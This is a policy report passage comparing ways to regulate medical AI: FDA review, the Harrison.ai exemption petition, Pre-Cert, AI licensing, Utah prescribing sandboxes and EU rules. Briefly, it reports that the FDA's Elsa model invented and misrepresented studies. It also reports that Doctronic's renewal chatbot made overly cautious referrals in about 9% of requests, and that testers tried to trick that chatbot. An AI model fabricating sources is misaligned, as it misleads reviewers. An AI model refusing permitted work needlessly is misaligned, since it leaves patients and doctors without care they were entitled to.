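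In July 2025, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. The agency's main safeguards are that staff don't have to use Elsa, that they remain responsible for their own work, and that the model doesn't train on companies' confidential data, which protects trade secrets but doesn't improve accuracy. To be sure a summary is right, a reviewer has to read the original document, which uses up much of the time saved. The FDA could measure the problem by giving Elsa old applications in which reviewers had found serious faults and counting how many of those faults it reports.

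The FDA introduced Elsa while it was losing staff. The health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025. It said it would spare reviewers, but the device centre had already dismissed some of its AI specialists that February and then asked some to return. Troy Tazbaz, who ran the device centre's digital health office, the Digital Health Center of Excellence, had left shortly before those dismissals. By July 2026 the commissioner and the chief AI officer had also left. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that Jeff Shuren, the device centre's former head, has started a venture capital fund with two former senior colleagues.

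These losses did not obviously slow authorisations. The FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, up from an average of about 230 a year in the previous two years. But many of those reviews probably began before the cuts, and the count doesn't measure how carefully reviewers worked. Guidance is easier to put off than reviews, which have deadlines. The January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices is still unfinished, and the agency has put AI on its guidance agenda for fiscal 2027. Its budget request for that year is only 3.3% higher than the year before.

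Encouraging developers also takes staff time. If TEMPO fills all 40 places and each company reports twice a year, FDA staff will have to read 80 reports a year on top of the usual applications.

### What Harrison.ai asked for

Harrison.ai, an Australian company, petitioned the FDA in October 2025. It wanted the agency to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review if the maker already had at least one clearance for a similar product. Carey, in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, sets out how this would have worked:

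- A company with a clearance for triage software, such as the bleed detector, could sell more triage software without a 510(k).
- A company with a clearance for software that detects or diagnoses disease could sell new products of either kind.
- The company would have to monitor each exempt product after sale, publish instructions inside the software and sell only to sites that train their users.
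- The existing rules on testing, manufacturing quality and complaints would still apply.

The FDA had done something similar in 2018, when it let companies that had passed one review of a genetic risk test sell further tests of that type without another review. The law also put the agency under time pressure, because the exemption takes effect automatically if the FDA doesn't respond to such a petition within 180 days (Aguilar, 2026).

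Harrison.ai argued that the current process makes companies cut down their products for the American market. A radiologist looks at a whole chest X-ray, but companies often seek clearance for one finding at a time. Harrison.ai also argued that very few adverse event reports involve this kind of software, and that radiologists can easily spot a fault because they look at the same images.

### Who supported it and who didn't

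The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. Innolitics (2026) analysed 20 and counted six in favour, six against and eight that supported the idea with conditions. It put ACR among the opponents, although ACR's letter mostly lists conditions for the FDA to impose if it agreed.

Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes several other responses to the petition. The AI company Lunit said that repeating the 510(k) process for every minor update or new type of lesion adds cost and delay for little gain in safety. The developer Quibim agreed but wanted compulsory transparency and training. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, strongly opposed the exemption and thought the current system filters out bad algorithms. RevealDx, a developer that had just received a clearance, asked the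 FDA to reject the whole petition. Its opposition is somewhat more persuasive because the exemption might have helped it too, although it might have helped larger rivals more.

RSNA argued that a company's success with one product is weak evidence that its next one will work. A company whose software can find cancer on a mammogram hasn't shown that it can make software that finds lung nodules on a CT scan, where the images, patients and likely mistakes are all different.

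ACR worried about losing the public summaries and suggested replacing them with public model cards. It also wanted companies to sell exempt products only to sites that agree to send data to a national registry. That would deal with the problem of getting hospitals to share their diagnoses, at least for these products. (ACR runs such a registry and named it as an example.)

### Why the FDA refused

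The FDA rejected the petition in a 16-page letter on 1 April 2026. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) and *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026) describe its reasons. The FDA did not accept that one clearance shows a company will develop its next product well. It thought that detection and diagnosis need different tests. It objected that manufacturers would decide how to control a product's risks and the agency would be unable to assess their plans, and called this "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health." It also disagreed that radiologists would notice most faults or that the small number of adverse event reports showed the software was safe.

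The refusal surprised people who expected the Trump administration to deregulate medical AI. Aguilar notes that the new head of the FDA's digital health office once worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary.

The objection about who controls the risks is partly legal, and more data would not resolve it. The other reasons are factual claims that someone could check.

**Do experienced companies make better applications?** The FDA looked back at every product it had cleared over several years in one category of detection or diagnosis software. It had put each application on hold, partly because of problems with performance tests or results, and many came from companies with an earlier clearance. The FDA sees this as proof that experience isn't enough, while Harrison.ai, in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, sees it as a sign that the FDA's demands are unreasonable.

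The statistic is no help in choosing between them, because if the FDA puts every application on hold, the hold rate is the same for experienced and new companies. It would be more useful to know what companies had to do after the hold. The review protected patients if companies had to retrain the model, narrow its use or correct an inflated accuracy figure, but it added little if they mostly supplied a missing table. The FDA has these records and could publish a comparison of first-time and repeat applicants without naming anyone.

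The evidence supports the FDA's doubt that radiologists would notice a fault in the AI. In the British experiment on automation bias, readers who used the AI found far fewer of the cancers it missed than readers working without it. The FDA also said that a doctor often can't tell a true alarm on a mammogram from a false one without a biopsy.

The FDA is right that a lack of reports doesn't mean a lack of harm. Missed findings rarely reach the public database, and false alarms generally aren't recorded as adverse events. The agency also suggested that its own reviews may explain why there are so few problems, but the incomplete reporting makes that as hard to prove as Harrison.ai's claim. STAT's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026) cites a Government Accountability Office report in which the FDA recognised that its monitoring was "inadequate". A registry like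 the one ACR proposed would give both sides better evidence.

TEMPO also lets companies sell first and prove effectiveness later, so the FDA doesn't object to that in principle. But the agency chooses each TEMPO company, reviews its monitoring plan, limits the number of places and eventually expects an application. The petition's proposal would have been permanently open to any company with one relevant clearance. In its August discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring, the trade Harrison.ai had proposed.

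The FDA told developers to use change control plans instead. These plans would help with the updates Lunit complained about, but not with Harrison.ai's main problem, adding new findings, which generally still requires a new application.

### Do American patients miss out?

American hospitals do seem to get narrower products than hospitals abroad. Harrison.ai has nine FDA clearances covering 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans, while it says radiologists in Sydney or London can use software that detects hundreds. AZmed, Radiobotics and Quibim also reported that their American products do much less than their European ones, according to Innolitics. These companies would all gain from looser rules, but the difference is easy to verify from their product labels.

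It is much less clear that patients are worse off as a result. Harrison.ai says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and blames regulation. But the FDA had authorised 1,094 radiology AI devices by the end of 2025. If hospitals use the available products so little, price, payment or doubts about usefulness probably matter as well. The company also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, which would make helpful software more valuable but isn't evidence that this software helps.

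Software that looks for many findings at once can also raise false alarms in many healthy patients, a problem that tests of single findings can miss. If the software checks an X-ray for 100 findings with a specificity of 99% for each, and the errors are independent, 63% of healthy patients will get at least one false alarm. Keeping that share below 10% would require a specificity of about 99.9% for each finding. This is a good reason to test the whole product together, as Harrison.ai wants to do, but it is also a reason to test it before sale.

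Delaying a product that works can lead to deaths. Suppose a good product prevents ten deaths a month, a bad one causes ten, and FDA review takes five months and catches every bad product. Reviewing a good product then leads to 50 preventable deaths. Skipping review of a bad one leads to 250 if nobody notices the problem for 25 months, which is how long one hospital would need to detect a moderate fall in the bleed detector's sensitivity. Under these assumptions, review saves lives overall if more than one product in six is bad. If a registry could identify a bad product within a month, that threshold would rise to five in six. So the case for Harrison.ai's proposal depends heavily on monitoring that mostly doesn't exist yet.

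The five months also leave out the time and money a company spends on studies before it applies. Harrison.ai objects most to reader studies, in which radiologists read scans with and without the software. If 15 radiologists each read 300 scans both ways, that makes 9,000 readings, and a product with many findings may need far more scans to include enough cases of each. The company would rather rely on tests of the software alone. ACR thought this might be reasonable if only people qualified to read the scans unaided could use the product. But in the German-led experiment, very experienced radiologists also did much worse when the AI was wrong, and a test of the software alone would not show that.

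Harrison.ai's request that the FDA accept more data from abroad is easier to support. Hospitals in Britain and Australia already use the broader products, so researchers could compare diagnoses, waiting times and patients' outcomes before and after each hospital installed one. If patients did better, the results would show roughly what Americans are missing, and the FDA could check whether American patients and scanners were similar enough for the results to apply. The company also wants the agency to record when a developer drops a finding or narrows a product's use in response to FDA feedback. According to Harrison.ai, the FDA doesn't do this systematically, so it can't tell how often its demands keep useful functions off the market rather than ineffective ones.

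## What other ways of regulating medical AI have been proposed or tried?

The FDA reviews medical AI one product at a time. Harrison.ai asked to skip that review because it already had a clearance, in effect asking the agency to trust the company instead. The FDA refused, although it had once spent five years testing a similar idea. Other proposals would regulate the hospital that uses the software, or license the software like a doctor. Utah is testing AI that renews prescriptions and, since October 2026, has also been testing AI that issues new ones.

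### Certifying the company

In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. The agency wanted to assess how well a company develops, tests and maintains its software, and then ask for less information about each product. In return, the company would monitor its products after sale.

The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes two kinds of test. In one, reviewers reexamined old applications, replacing some of the software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. In the other, the agency planned to compare the ordinary review of new De Novo requests with a mock application based on the appraisal. Summaries with an intermediate level of detail "prompted more questions than they answered", but reviewers could work with either a plain statement that a company had passed or a full report on the appraisal.

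Existing law limited the Pre-Cert pilot in several ways. Only nine companies took part, because a federal agency needs White House approval to collect the same information from ten or more. The FDA could use the new approach only for De Novo requests, which left few devices to test it on. Each De Novo decision would also have created special controls for every later device of that type, including devices from companies that the FDA had never appraised. And the agency couldn't make the nine companies hand over anything the law didn't already require. The FDA concluded that Pre-Cert was impractical without a new statute. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned of this early on and felt vindicated.

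The pilot also had problems that a new statute would not have solved. The FDA collected 250 possible measures of a company's quality, such as complaints, defects and how often it had to withdraw an update, but set no criteria before the first appraisals, and the results were too vague to support decisions. The agency also found that an appraisal could not replace a review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, the class that includes most medical AI. Because the pilot had only nine volunteer companies and few devices, the FDA could not tell whether companies that score well make more accurate software.

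RSNA later also argued against Harrison.ai that a company good at one product may be bad at the next. Supporters of company certification can reply that much of an application isn't about the product. For example, a company that fixes bugs the same way for ten products describes the process ten times. The FDA agreed that it could consider such information once for several devices. That would save the maker of the bleed detector some paperwork, but the company would still have to test the software on scans.

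### Regulating the hospital

Scott Gottlieb, who was FDA commissioner when Pre-Cert began, has proposed separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres both develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants Congress to write the rules, because he thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

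A 1988 federal law regulates American medical laboratories as institutions. Each laboratory needs a certificate and a qualified director, and it must check that a test works before using it on patients. For many tests, it must also analyse samples from an outside body that knows the right answers. If Congress applied similar rules to AI, a hospital that built its own bleed detector would have to put someone in charge of it, test it on local scans, and regularly run it on outside scans with known diagnoses.

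Local rules might help with cases like Epic's second sepsis model. It needed very different alert thresholds at different health systems, so no single national review could have set the right threshold for all of them.

But a hospital that tests its own invention has a reason to be lenient. Testing on outside scans would help, though hospitals would still need to pool their results to detect drift. Limiting the scheme to academic centres makes sense because they have statisticians, but it would benefit patients at small rural hospitals least.

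Congress would have to decide what happens when a hospital shares its model. The European Union lets hospitals make devices for their own use without the usual certification. The hospitals may not transfer the device to another legal entity, and they must justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. The second condition would rule out many hospital-built models if Congress adopted it, because the United States has more than 1,600 authorisations.

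### Licensing AI like a doctor

Some researchers think that generative AI has become too versatile for device law and that regulators should license it as they license clinicians. The most detailed plan is *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, which Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman explained it in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors:

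1. The AI sits all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialist exams, and must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It then works in the clinic under supervision, much like a newly qualified doctor, while clinicians review its cases.
3. If it performs well over a set number of patients, it gets a licence for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.
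4. The licence expires after one or two years unless the AI qualifies for renewal, and monitoring continues throughout.

Language models have been passing medical exams for years, but people using them still do badly at identifying medical problems. So the supervised period would have to be the main test. It could catch failures that an exam misses, such as errors that arise when a patient describes symptoms badly, but only if it is long enough. If an AI gives seriously dangerous advice to one patient in 1,000, it has a 14% chance of seeing 2,000 supervised patients without doing so.

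Bergman argues for licensing mainly because of the shortage of doctors. AI that helps doctors can stretch their time only so far, whereas AI that handles some patients alone adds capacity. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) instead begins its case for licensing with the mismatch between language models and rules written for software with one narrow task. According to an accompanying editorial, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools. The bleed detector could therefore stay with the FDA.

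#### Who would issue the licence, and who would pay for mistakes?

The proposals differ on who should be in charge. Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department. Developers' fees would fund it, and its decisions would bind the states. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a federal licensing board, but they would also use existing bodies. According to Penn LDI's summary of their plan, the FDA would assess a model before release, selected health systems would supervise its "residency", and state medical boards would handle discipline.

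Bakul Patel, who once ran the FDA's digital health work and is now at Google, and David Blumenthal have proposed something similar. In their plan, the certifier could be the FDA or a new public-private board, according to *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026). Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies are lobbying for one national system rather than having to apply in 50 states.

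An AI system has no money or career to lose, so a licence in its name doesn't settle who pays when it harms someone. Bressman and colleagues propose holding the supervising clinician and the institution liable for high-risk functions or under a restricted licence, and making the developer liable as the AI acts more independently. This gives developers a reason to be careful about claiming that their AI can act independently. It seems less fair to supervising clinicians, who would be liable for errors that the experiments on automation bias suggest they will often miss.

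The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would give AI providers a two-year provisional licence and protect them from some liability if they substantially comply with the rules. Companies might need this protection to take part, but it would shift part of the cost of early mistakes to patients.

Discipline is also harder with software. When a state suspends a doctor, that doctor's patients have to find another, but suspending a model used in 300 rural clinics would remove it from all of them on the same day. Bergman's clinic has few or no doctors to take over, so a regulator may hesitate to suspend the model. The Cicero Institute's bill at least requires companies to have a plan for continuing care if they shut down.

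### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone furthest in practice. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test AI, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use a chatbot to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the chatbot covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. It may not handle controlled substances, start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan.

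The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for its immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a refill is a medical decision, since someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. The state refused. Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. In the second phase, clinicians would review renewals soon after the AI issued them, and in the third they would check a random sample. (Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample in the second phase already.)

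#### Results of the renewal pilot

Doctronic has published results for the first five months, all from the phase in which a doctor must approve every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate.

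The 97% agreement rate is biased in the system's favor because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. Nobody checked whether the first doctor had wrongly approved any renewals. A fairer test would also send a random sample of approved renewals to a second doctor who didn't know what the AI or the first doctor had decided. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

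The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and the reviewers considered 31% of those referrals (about 9% of all requests) overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests, which would save doctors' time, but these results come from the unadjusted system.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update published about three months into the pilot. Outside testers who tried to trick the chatbot had found potential weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

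#### The acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health's app issue new prescriptions for acne, which the company says is the first in the country. Adults answer questions and scan their faces from five angles, and the app proposes a treatment in 10 to 15 minutes. It prescribes only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

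Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, sets out the company's three stages:

| Stage | Who is treated | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 patients | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
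| 3 | Later patients | A doctor checks a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or referral | None given |

Becker's Hospital Review describes the final sample as weekly. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. No results had appeared by early December.

These targets are a weaker test than they look. If doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be from about 89% to 98%. The doctors also see the AI's proposal before they decide, which may sway them. If 500 patients had no serious adverse events, that would show only that such events affect fewer than about one patient in 170. Serious adverse events from acne creams should be rare even if the AI often chooses the wrong cream. A more likely problem is that the app mistakes another skin condition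 for acne, and the patient spends months on the wrong cream.

Still, acne is a sensible place to start, because most mistakes will be minor and patients can see whether their skin improves. The staged design also gives Utah a doctor's opinion on each of a product's first few hundred real cases, which the FDA rarely has. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, mentions about 40 further proposals. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports that other states are also setting up sandboxes, and that the head of the Coalition for Health AI sees a lack of proof that the tools work as a bigger obstacle than policy.

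### Can a state permit what the FDA has not reviewed?

Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not federal law. Its contract with Nolla Health leaves the company subject to all federal laws and responsible for any federal permits (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The contract also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, which is the opposite of the Cicero Institute's approach.

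Nolla's app looks very much like a medical device. It analyses images of a patient's face and recommends treatment directly to that patient, so it fails at least two of the four criteria that exempt decision-support software. Doctronic's chatbot doesn't analyse images, but it also deals with patients rather than professionals. The FDA could decide not to enforce the device rules against either, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

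Supporters of state licensing argue that such software is practising medicine, which the states regulate. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from ALEC, a conservative network of state legislators, would define autonomous clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". A similar argument succeeded in March 2025, when a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule on tests that laboratories develop themselves, partly because it considered the testing a professional service. But a laboratory test involves trained staff at every stage, while Nolla sells the same software to anyone who downloads it. A state also cannot change the federal definition of a device by calling the software a service.

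The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would allow an AI system to prescribe a drug if the state permitted it and the FDA had authorised the system as a device. The bill would settle who decides whether AI can prescribe, but companies would need both permissions and would probably still face different rules in each state.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's medical regulator, the MHRA, has run a sandbox called the AI Airlock since 2024. Companies whose products don't fit the existing rules work with the regulator and the health service to find out what evidence those products need. Philips was an early participant, with generative AI that summarises radiology reports. Taking part doesn't give a company permission to sell anything. The Airlock mainly looks for gaps in the rules, whereas Utah and the FDA's TEMPO pilot use real patients to find out whether a product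 works. The Airlock therefore exposes patients to less risk but provides less evidence about whether they would benefit. American and British officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

The European Union also regulates the product, but its device law covers more software than American law does. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, even if a doctor can check its reasoning. Congress exempted much of that software from American device law in 2016. The maker of a product in class IIa or higher pays a private "notified body", designated by a national government, to check it. The FDA checks products itself.

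The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for devices that contain AI and need a notified body's review, which it classes as "high-risk." Their makers must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records and design the devices so that people can oversee them. Hospitals that use these devices must assign competent staff to oversee the AI, monitor how it works, tell the maker about risks and keep its logs. No American law puts a comparable set of duties on hospitals that use AI.

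None of this applies to medical devices yet. The duties were due to start in August 2027, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in the National Law Review, they will now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and on 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI.

Some radiology companies sell much broader software in Europe than in the United States, even though Europe has more rules. The evidence reviewers require for each function seems to affect how capable products are more than the number of laws does.

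### One product under each design

Suppose a company sells an app that uses a language model to advise patients about their symptoms, and it releases a new version every month.

| Design | Before launch | Each monthly version | Who is best placed to notice a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA today | The FDA reviews the app | No new application if a change control plan covers it | The company |
| Certified company | The FDA appraises the company and reviews the app's clinical performance | The company releases it under its own procedures | The company, which monitors the app after sale |
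| Regulated hospital | The hospital tests the app on its patients | The hospital tests it again | The hospital |
| Licensed AI | Exams and supervised practice | Unclear between renewals | Supervising clinicians and the licensing body |
| Utah's stages | The state vets a safety plan | Depends on the agreement | Doctors who check a sample |
| European Union | A notified body reviews the app | No new review if the maker agreed the change in advance | The company and, from 2028, the hospital |

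Monthly updates are hardest for designs that build trust through experience. Nolla's first two stages together last at least 12 weeks, so a product updated monthly would never reach the third stage if each version had to restart at the first. If each version instead started at the stage the last one had reached, patients would get a version that no doctor had supervised. Having doctors check a sample of cases offers limited protection. Suppose the app advises 1,000 people a month, doctors check 100 of those cases, and an update raises the share of bad advice from 1% to 3%. The sample will still contain at most one bad case about a fifth of the time, and the next version will be out by the time doctors have reviewed it.

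A yearly licence has the same difficulty, since the AI could go through a dozen versions between exams. The comparison with doctors is least helpful here, because a doctor who passed an exam in January is recognisably the same doctor in June. Hospital rules and the EU's duties for hospitals wouldn't help if patients download the app at home, because no hospital is there to test it.

Company certification is best suited to the pace of change, but the FDA's pilot suggests that it would be too weak for an app like this. A change control plan at least requires every version to pass a test before release, and it could be combined with a licence that limits what the app may do. One of Utah's listed long-term options divides the work similarly, with the FDA evaluating the AI's training, the state monitoring its "digital residency", and the state's licensing division dealing with problems after that.
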